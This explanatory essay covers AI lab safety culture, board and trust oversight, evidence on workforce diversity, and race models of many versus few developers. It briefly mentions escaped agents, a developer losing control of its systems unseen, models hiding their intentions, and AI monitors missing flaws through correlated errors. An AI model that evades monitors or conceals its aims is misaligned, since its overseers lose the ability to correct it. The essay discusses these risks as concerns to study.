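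In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He objected to its practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and wanted it to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

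Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, had made much the same complaint when he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune (2024)). If Robinson is right, more than two years of prominent departures had not fixed the problem.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that people who prioritise safety should leave because safety teams are not slowing the race enough and their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire people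 who prioritise safety.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and says that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). If everyone who shared his worries left, the company would probably keep training models with a staff less inclined to object. But staying helps only if their objections have some effect. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but that the pace inside OpenAI made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can also remove the posts, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its seven-person mission alignment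 team in early 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026).

Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on the job. When a researcher who makes models more capable leaves, the company loses little safety work. Someone who runs the system that detects escaped agents is harder to spare, at least until a competent replacement arrives. Bengio's advice therefore seems better suited to people like Coxon than to people like Hubinger.

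Staff can also take their knowledge of how a developer works to an organisation that inspects developers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, and argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing (Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026)). Employees can act together without resigning, and a company can't replace several hundred critics as easily as one. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown.

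### What boards and trusts can do

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and OpenAI's board tried to use that power in November 2023. At the time, this nonprofit board controlled the company's for-profit business and had no duty to make money for investors. It dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

The OpenAI board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote but offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in the dismissal but then supported Altman's return,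 according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else. Sherry reports that some directors felt he had told them too little about his investments in other companies for them to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The board also explained its decision so vaguely that employees had little reason to take its side. Staff can warn the public about a company, but they can also defeat its board, especially when the board's decision threatens their shares.

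Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from financial pressure. Under the design it described in 2023, the trustees would hold no shares in Anthropic and would gain, in stages, the power to elect a majority of its directors. This could make the board more independent of investors, but Anthropic would still need their money, and its staff could still leave. The original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

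A trustee who owns no shares has less reason to ignore a danger, but may not hear about it. Reports from staff and outside assessors, such as the unredacted report that OpenAI's safety committee will get from Transluce, could help. If directors had to stop a project, they could show such a report to employees and investors in confidence and make a better case than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

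## Does a more diverse workforce build safer AI?

Staff can warn about a danger only if one of them has noticed it. Advocates of a more diverse workforce claim that mixed teams notice more problems, that women and members of minorities build less biased software, and that different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Almost all the evidence concerns discrimination or ordinary business results, not catastrophic risk.

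### Who works in AI

Women made up 26 percent of hires for AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of hires for other jobs, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Their share was lower still in the jobs with the most influence over frontier models. Men got 82 percent of new jobs as "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI labs. The median advertised salary for that job is $223,000. Data annotators, who label examples for models to learn from, have a median salary of $51,000, and about half of them are women.

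The gap is also wide in senior posts. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* that, across 27 countries, women hold 13 percent of the most senior technology posts at AI companies and 20 percent of head of AI posts.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds no meaningful progress in any country since 2010. Even in Saudi Arabia, Australia and Canada, where the share is relatively high, women make up only 30 to 32 percent of AI researchers and developers. But the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age*, a 2025 paper written with LinkedIn, says the gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. The Forum's figures come from LinkedIn profiles, so the narrowing could partly reflect more women listing AI skills, without a similar rise in women's share of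 the people who build models.

Estimates of women's share of the AI workforce depend heavily on the definition used. In WomenTech Network's comparison, women made up 34.3 percent of AI professionals on LinkedIn in the United States in 2025, but only 26 percent of that year's new hires. If both figures used the same definition, women's share of the workforce would probably soon fall.

These figures cover only gender. They do not show how much AI staff vary in race, training or viewpoint, or who works on safety at the leading developers.

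### Do women and minorities write less biased software?

The best evidence comes from *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), an experiment at Columbia University. About 400 machine learning engineers were each asked to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the kind of details found on a job application. Most were taking an intensive university course, and 60 were freelancers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, 8.2 million in total.

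Those people had all taken a standardised test run by the OECD, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. Employers can rarely do this because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

Cowgill and colleagues assigned the engineers at random to four groups. Three of the groups got training data that left out some kinds of people more than others. A company's records have the same problem if they cover only the people it hired.

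| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

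Most of the bias came from the training data. Better data also led engineers to spend more hours on the task and respond more to rewards for accuracy. This extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data.

The researchers found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, or that engineers did so if they showed less unconscious bias about women and careers on a psychological test. These results count against the idea that a company can make its software fairer just by changing who writes it.

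The result for women is more reliable than the result for Black and Latino engineers. About 29 percent of the engineers were women, or roughly 116 people. Only about 5 percent were Black or Latino, or around 20 people spread over four groups, and an experiment could easily miss a real difference among so few people. The engineers also had to use the data they were given. Companies choose which data to collect, and the experiment did not test whether a more varied staff would make that choice better.

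Still, a company worried about discrimination in its hiring tool should probably check the data before the demographics of its engineers. It would also be unfair to expect the few women on a team to prevent bias that comes from the data.

### Do mixed teams notice more problems?

Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis software, has said she became interested in the subject when a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Her story shows how personal experience can lead someone to run a test that nobody else thought of. But she was a researcher at MIT, not an employee of the companies she audited, so the story is equally an argument for outside testing.

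People who build AI also say that diversity helps them. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people from four AI teams at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The teams' projects included face recognition, education and tools for people with disabilities. The researchers grouped the answers into six roles for diversity:

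- bringing in different perspectives that help to identify bias;
- adding empathy for the people who will use the system;
- addressing discrimination that already exists in society;
- making decisions more inclusive;
- acting as a safeguard against bias;
- broadening how the team thinks about a problem.

Several of these overlap, and all of them are beliefs held by staff. The researchers did not compare the teams' software with software from less varied teams, or count the biases that each team caught. They chose projects where staff were available and the company would let them talk, and found some participants through other participants. People who thought diversity made no difference may have been less likely to take part. The researchers also framed their research question as what role diversity plays in finding and reducing bias, which assumes that it plays one.

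The interviews suggest how diversity might work, which a later study could test. They do not contradict the study by Cowgill and colleagues, in which engineers each worked alone on a narrow numerical task. Even if no member of a mixed team would write fairer software alone, the team could notice more problems because one person can point out a problem to the rest.

### When mistakes cancel out

Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage of diversity. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar mistakes, so if one man's program overestimated someone's score, another man's program was more likely to do so too. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, even if the woman's program was no more accurate than the men's.

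Suppose two people predict the same number, and each person's errors have a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the errors spread around their average. The correlation between the two people's errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, the average prediction has an error of (e₁ + e₂)/2. The variance of that error is (1 + 1 + 2r)/4, or (1 + r)/2, which is 0.9 when r is 0.8 and 0.6 when r is 0.2.

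With n people, the variance is r + (1 − r)/n, which falls toward r as the group grows.

| People whose predictions are averaged | Variance if r = 0.8 | Variance if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| A very large number | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Two people whose errors are only weakly correlated do better than a thousand people who make much the same mistakes. A company with a large but uniform staff could therefore gain more from hiring one person who makes different mistakes than from doubling its headcount.

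Averaging does not remove a shared bias, so a mixed team is no substitute for better data. If both programs rate women 5 points too low, their average is also 5 points too low, whatever the correlation between their other errors.

Ability matters too. Suppose the second person is less accurate, with an error variance of 2, but the correlation between the two people's errors is only 0.2. The average of their estimates then has a variance of about 0.89, slightly lower than with an equally accurate colleague at a correlation of 0.8. But if the second person's variance is 3, the average has a variance of about 1.17, and the first person would do better alone.

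Similar reasoning applies to safety work, which often involves spotting a flaw rather than estimating a number. Suppose two reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. At a correlation of 0.2 it is about 13 percent, and at 0.8 it is about 26 percent, so a second reviewer who tends to miss the same flaws adds little. The same is true of AI models that check each other's work, since their errors can also be correlated.

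Hiring someone who sees different problems helps only if that person's objection can at least prompt colleagues to look more closely. A team that decides by majority vote may overrule the one person who saw the flaw, and a manager may ignore an employee who dissents.

Demographic background is also only a rough guide to whether two people make the same mistakes. Two women who studied under the same professor may think more alike than two men from different fields. A developer could measure how much staff members' mistakes overlap directly, by asking them to review the same cases independently and checking which pairs miss different things.

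### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim when they published a theorem that they said shows that "diversity trumps ability". Page later wrote that this was as true as 1 + 1 = 2, and that a company choosing 200 people from thousands of smart candidates should not simply pick the highest scorers.

The theorem concerns a search for the best of a fixed number of possible solutions. Each problem solver is a rule that starts from one solution and moves to another that is at least as good, or stays put. Using the same rule twice in a row achieves nothing more. A group works in turn, with each member starting where the last one stopped. Hong and Page assume three further things:

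- every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution;
- whenever the group has not reached the best solution, at least one of the solvers can make progress;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

The full set of solvers, working together, therefore always finds the best solution, while many copies of the best solver may not, because they all get stuck in the same places. Under the theorem, a large enough group of solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger draw.

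The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains this with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for a kind of solver, and the first kind is the best. If you roll the die 50 times, you will almost certainly get a random group with at least one of each kind, which always succeeds. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 solvers, they will almost certainly all be copies of the first kind, so they sometimes fail.

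The theorem's proof needs an extra condition, that no two solutions have the same value, and Thompson gives a counterexample without it. She argues that with this condition the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, and that it has nothing to do with hiring. An employer cannot draw 50 copies of people from a pool of six applicants, and ten people painting a house do not all paint the same wall. The random group wins because it contains every kind of solver, including the best one, and no employer can hire every kind of person.

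Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation with 6,840 search rules, in which ten randomly chosen rules working together beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but disagreed about the cause. When she chose groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, each did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

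Her test shows that more diversity is not always better, but diversity may still have mattered. In the run she published, several of the ten best rules used the same three numbers in different orders. Rules that similar may well have often got stuck in the same places.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant and says she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but it accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with Thompson and responds to Page's reply to her.

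Part of the disagreement is about how a theorem like this should be used. It can illustrate how people with different methods might help each other when they get stuck. Page makes a similar case in *Making the Difference*, where he argues that different tools can be worth more in combination than separately. But the theorem cannot show how often people help each other in this way in a real company, or how much ability an employer should give up to get that benefit, so Thompson is right that it does not justify a hiring policy.

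The theorem is especially weak as an argument about AI safety, because it assumes that somebody in the pool can always make progress. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to tell whether a highly capable model is hiding its intentions, in which case a company could hire every kind of expert and still make no progress. The theorem is also about diversity in problem-solving methods, so it applies to demographic diversity, such as race or gender, only to the extent that people of different backgrounds use different methods.

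### What happens in real teams

The mathematics of averaging does not account for how people work together. Colleagues with different experience may contribute more ideas, but they may also misunderstand or distrust each other. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in 13 languages to see which effect is larger.

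The two effects nearly cancel out. The average correlation between a team's diversity and its performance was 0.024, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Diversity therefore accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance.

| Kind of diversity or team | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Demographic (such as gender, age or ethnicity) | 0.014 |
| Cognitive (such as education or personality) | 0.020 |
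| Job-related (such as role or length of service) | 0.042 |
| Any kind, in research and development teams | 0.058 |

Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 was too small to matter much, and all of these are below it. The correlation for research and development teams, the most relevant to AI developers, is small but higher than for other teams, mostly because of job-related diversity. This suggests that a developer would gain more from mixing specialists than from mixing demographic groups.

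The figure for demographic diversity may be too high. The researchers found only about a third as many published studies with a significant harmful effect as they expected, perhaps because journals or authors were reluctant to publish such results. The average also mostly reflects gender and age, since only 9 percent of the results on demographic diversity concerned race or ethnicity.

Although the average correlation is near zero, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that it lies between −0.17 and 0.22 in most settings, so diversity seems to help some teams and hurt others. They could not test whether diversity helps more when people feel safe to speak up, because too few studies had recorded this. The correlations also don't establish that diversity affects performance, since successful companies may find it easier to attract a diverse staff.

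Performance in these studies means things like profits, productivity and new ideas. A team could do well on all of them while building something dangerous. Wallrich and colleagues also point out that the moral and legal case for equal opportunity does not depend on whether diverse teams perform better.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring safety. It examined 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 American companies from 2002 to 2013. As companies added women to their boards, they recalled products with the most dangerous defects sooner. They also recalled more products with minor defects, which are easier to avoid recalling.

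Companies with at least one female director recalled the most dangerous products 28 days sooner than those with none, a 35 percent reduction, according to Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?*. However, the improvement appeared only on boards with two or more women, as the researchers explain in The Conversation's *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*. One possible reason is that a lone dissenter is easier to overrule, although the study did not observe what directors said in meetings.

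A month is a long time for a patient with a faulty heart stent, so this effect matters more in practice than anything in the meta-analysis, but it is less certain. Nobody assigned directors to companies at random, and a company that appoints more women may also be changing in other ways, such as by hiring more careful managers. Wowak and colleagues tried several statistical methods to rule out such explanations, but these can only reduce the doubt. Boards deciding on a recall also know about the defect already, so the study gives no reason to think that the same directors would have found it.

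### The argument about catastrophic risk

Researchers who study catastrophic risk have faced criticism for being too alike. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field grew out of a narrow set of beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". These beliefs are that humans should use technology to become something greater, that the best future has the most total wellbeing, and that protecting the distant future is overwhelmingly important.

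Few people hold all three ideas. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second idea. In a 2007 survey of a leading transhumanist association, which promotes the first idea, 90 percent of respondents were men. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few billionaires.

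Cremer and Kemp say that these values can distort what researchers recommend. If any permanent failure to reach advanced technology counts as a catastrophe, then stopping a dangerous technology is itself a risk. Their example is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development.

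Cremer and Kemp argue that the field already has political influence, in response to the objection that scholars only explore ideas and do not make decisions. For example, the UN Secretary-General had referred to existential risk in a major report, and Britain's prime minister had cited Ord. The field's influence has grown since 2021, so the objection is weaker now.

A better reply is that a uniform group can change its mind. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, one of the billionaire-funded organisations that Cremer and Kemp list, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Employees of leading AI companies made a similar call in an open letter this July. People close to the field therefore considered an option that Cremer and Kemp thought it had neglected. A more varied group may have considered it sooner, but there is no way to check.

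Cremer and Kemp also accept that unpopular beliefs can be true, and that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction. Their argument is strongest on questions of value, such as how much risk a society should accept in return for new medicines. It is much weaker on factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because the answer does not depend on the tester's moral views.

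Some critics also say that AI safety work relies too heavily on people with technical training. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, and that researchers must also consider society and a wider range of people's values. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) goes further and proposes treating alignment as a problem for social science. When Britain set up the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute criticised the taskforce for seeking almost only technical experts, but agreed that the government needed many of them.

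Critics reply that widening the definition of AI safety makes it less clear. One person quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* says that preventing human extinction is obviously different from making an image generator show more varied car mechanics. Critics complain that people who care mainly about the second problem benefit when both are called AI safety. This is a fair objection to treating all harms as one, and a small safety team that takes on every social problem will have less time for the worst ones.

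But it is a poor objection to hiring people with different training to work on catastrophic risk itself. For example, OpenAI failed to act on the early signs before the Hugging Face attack partly because of poor communication inside the company. Sociologists and accident investigators have studied such failures for decades, and a developer that employs only computer scientists may not think to look for them.

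No study has tested whether developers with a more varied staff build models that are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Frontier developers are too few to compare and differ in too many other ways, and no one can measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

Researchers could test a smaller part of the claim by giving the same model to two red teams of equal size, one made up only of security engineers and the other including a biologist, a fraud investigator and a psychologist. If the mixed team found more serious flaws in the same number of hours, and the result held for other teams and models, developers would have a much better reason to recruit testers from different fields.

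### The retreat from diversity programmes

American companies have had less encouragement to diversify their staff since January 21, 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked a 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action in employment. His new order requires contractors to certify that they do not run diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so their lawyers have reason to be cautious even about programmes that are probably legal.

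Meta had told its staff earlier that month that it was ending its diversity programmes, including its practice of ensuring that managers considered a varied set of candidates. In February 2025, Google dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups.

It is hard to tell how this has affected who works in AI. The 26 percent figure for women's share of new hires covers a single year, and women's share of AI jobs was low long before the programmes ended. There was never good evidence that the programmes made frontier models safer, so there is no good evidence that the retreat has made them more dangerous. The loss to people who miss out on well-paid jobs is easier to identify, but it concerns fairness to workers rather than what the models do.

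The government's changes to technical guidance may matter more for discrimination. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. If Cowgill and colleagues are right that most bias comes from data, guidance that leads companies to test their data and results is more useful than a hiring target. A company that stops running those tests could sell a discriminatory product even if its staff is diverse.

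### Asking the people affected

A developer can also learn from people it does not employ. A woman who works at an AI company does not represent all women, and a well-paid engineer of any background may know little about applying for welfare benefits through an automated system. Some of the people most exposed to a system's mistakes, such as prisoners or young children, will never work for the company that makes it.

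For catastrophic risk, Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers survey the public's moral views and use deliberative methods, in which ordinary people learn about a question and discuss it before giving their opinion. The public could then help decide which risks are worth taking, while specialists estimate how large those risks are.

At least one experiment has tested public input on a language model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

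The experiment measured a difference in a model's behaviour, which the interviews with AI teams did not. But it was a single experiment with one model, and Anthropic and its partner decided whom to ask and how to turn votes into rules. The participants were all American, while the company's products are used around the world. The result also concerns social bias. A thousand members of the public could tell a developer how cautious to be about biological weapons, but not whether its tests would detect a dangerous model.

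Consultation can also be done for show. A company might hold a few meetings after it has designed the product, then advertise them as proof that it listened. People outside the company have even less power than its staff to make it change its plans. A consultation's effect would be easier to judge if the company published what people had asked for, what it changed as a result, and why it rejected the rest.

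## Is it safer to have many AI developers or few?

Having more developers makes it harder for one company to gain unchecked power, but it probably also makes a dangerous race more likely. It protects against shared failures less than one might expect, because AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The evidence on racing comes mostly from mathematical models, while the evidence on shared mistakes comes from studies of real AI systems.

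### The case for many

A company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's could dictate terms to its customers and perhaps to governments. If it then became careless, few people could stop it.

OpenAI's leaders make a version of this argument. Altman and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". OpenAI gains from selling AI as widely as possible. They are also writing largely about access to AI, which is different from having many developers. If everyone used an assistant made by OpenAI, the benefits would be widespread but one company would still control the assistant. Altman partly concedes this in *Our principles* (2026), where he writes that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. He and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could slow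 frontier development when necessary, so they evidently don't think spreading power is enough.

Having several developers also gives customers an alternative when one model fails. A hospital is safer if it can switch to another company's model, as long as that model does not have the same fault.

Rivals can also expose each other's faults. They have the expertise to find weaknesses in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to publicise them. They can also confirm or correct each other's work without meaning to. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in internet cryptography, which made the discovery more credible than if only one company had announced it. Meta's hacking incident came to light a week after Anthropic disclosed the problem behind it. If there were only one developer, outsiders would have nothing to compare its claims with.

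### The case for few

Having fewer developers would reduce the competitive pressure to release models early and make inspection easier. METR has six people inside Anthropic. Putting a team of that size in each of 20 developers would require 120 people, and few people have the necessary skills.

Each additional developer of a dangerous model gives thieves another target, and they only have to succeed once. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance each year of having its model stolen by a criminal group. If there are five developers and their security fails independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵). If all five had the same weaknesses and were always robbed together, the chance would remain 2 percent.

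Independent failures improve safety when harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. For example, if three models check the same program for a security flaw, the flaw gets through only if all three miss it. But when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds another chance of disaster, and making the developers different from each other does not remove that risk.

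### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI and has influenced much of the later work. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

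Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If both choose a safety level of 1, their scores are −0.4 and −0.5, so the first team wins and there is no disaster. If the second team cuts its safety to 0.8, its score rises to −0.3 and it wins, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The first team can regain the lead by cutting its safety to just below 0.9, which gives the second team a reason to cut again.

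How much safety the teams give up depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader has chosen safety level s, its chance of avoiding disaster. The second team is 0.1 behind in capability, so it must lower its own safety to just below s − 0.1 to win. Winning is then worth about s − 0.1 to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = 0.1/e.

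If e is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The leader then has a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.1 or less, neither team gains by cutting safety.

The race becomes more dangerous as the top two teams get closer in capability. Adding teams tends to narrow that gap, because the model draws every team's capability at random from the same range. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e set to 0.5. A team can make up for almost any lack of skill by cutting safety when capability runs only from 0 to 1, but skill usually decides the race when the range is 0 to 6.

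| What each team knows | Capability 0 to 1, two teams | Capability 0 to 1, five teams | Capability 0 to 6, two teams | Capability 0 to 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

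In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. This result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, and a developer can be transparent about its safeguards without revealing that. Secrecy can also make rivals assume the worst. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which uses a different model, finds that competition does limited damage when firms have full information, but that firms may race to disaster if they doubt each other's rationality.

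Several assumptions affect the results. In the model, each new team is as likely to lead as any other, but a real start-up may be too far behind to put any pressure on the leaders. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, although real customers may prefer a more reliable product. The model also treats the losers as harmless, but a real developer in third place can lose control of an AI system too, so extra developers may add danger even if they don't make anyone race harder.

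### What newer models of the race add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and spends a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer in a catastrophe.

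This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. They may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down but see little point in slowing down alone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The race runs from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable.

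| Developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two, racing | 53% |
| Three, racing | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 81% |
| Three, following a common rule on speed | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values to fit it, so these figures are not forecasts. The differences between the rows are more informative, although they also depend on the assumptions. Going from three developers to two reduces the risk much less than making all three follow the same rule, so in this model the number of developers matters less than whether they can agree to slow down.

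The table also assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own danger, having more developers doesn't necessarily make each one race harder, because each has a smaller chance of winning. But the total risk still rose with each developer Gan added, up to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly promises to slow down, its rivals should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan is less optimistic. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one developer leads the others to slow down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each developer would have anyway. The prize must be more than 3 times as large with three developers, and more than 15 times as large with five. One company's restraint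 is therefore less likely to spread when there are many developers.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms deciding when to release a product that might be unsafe. Releasing first wins customers, and this advantage is worth more when both products are likely to turn out safe. Both are more likely to be safe if they use similar technology, because similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together. Two developers with nearly identical technology could therefore be particularly risky, because they would have a strong incentive to release early and little protection against shared faults. But competition can also make firms release too late, because each may wait to see what happens to the other's product.

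Some evidence suggests that real people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants play a simplified race. Their position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, but their general willingness to take risks did not predict it after accounting for the course of the game. A game has no safety team, regulator or lawsuits, so the result supports the idea of competitive pressure but doesn't show how strong that pressure is in a real company.

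### Do models from different developers fail independently?

Suppose three models each miss 10 percent of the dangerous flaws in a computer program. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of the flaws (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the models are identical, they will all miss the same 10 percent, so the second and third are useless as checks.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens.

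In the paper's example, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own recruiter, the second firm has an independent ranking and may well get its recruiter's first choice. Under fairly general conditions, both firms will prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet together they will hire worse people than they would have with separate recruiters. This happens only if the algorithm's advantage is small enough.

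*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, calculates a limit on how much monoculture could reduce overall welfare in a different model of a hiring market, and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

Firms that buy models from different companies may still end up with something close to a monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random guessing.

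Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The best models may therefore be the least useful for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

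Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since two students who had never met might both choose the same tempting wrong answer. But the agreement is no less of a problem for anyone relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

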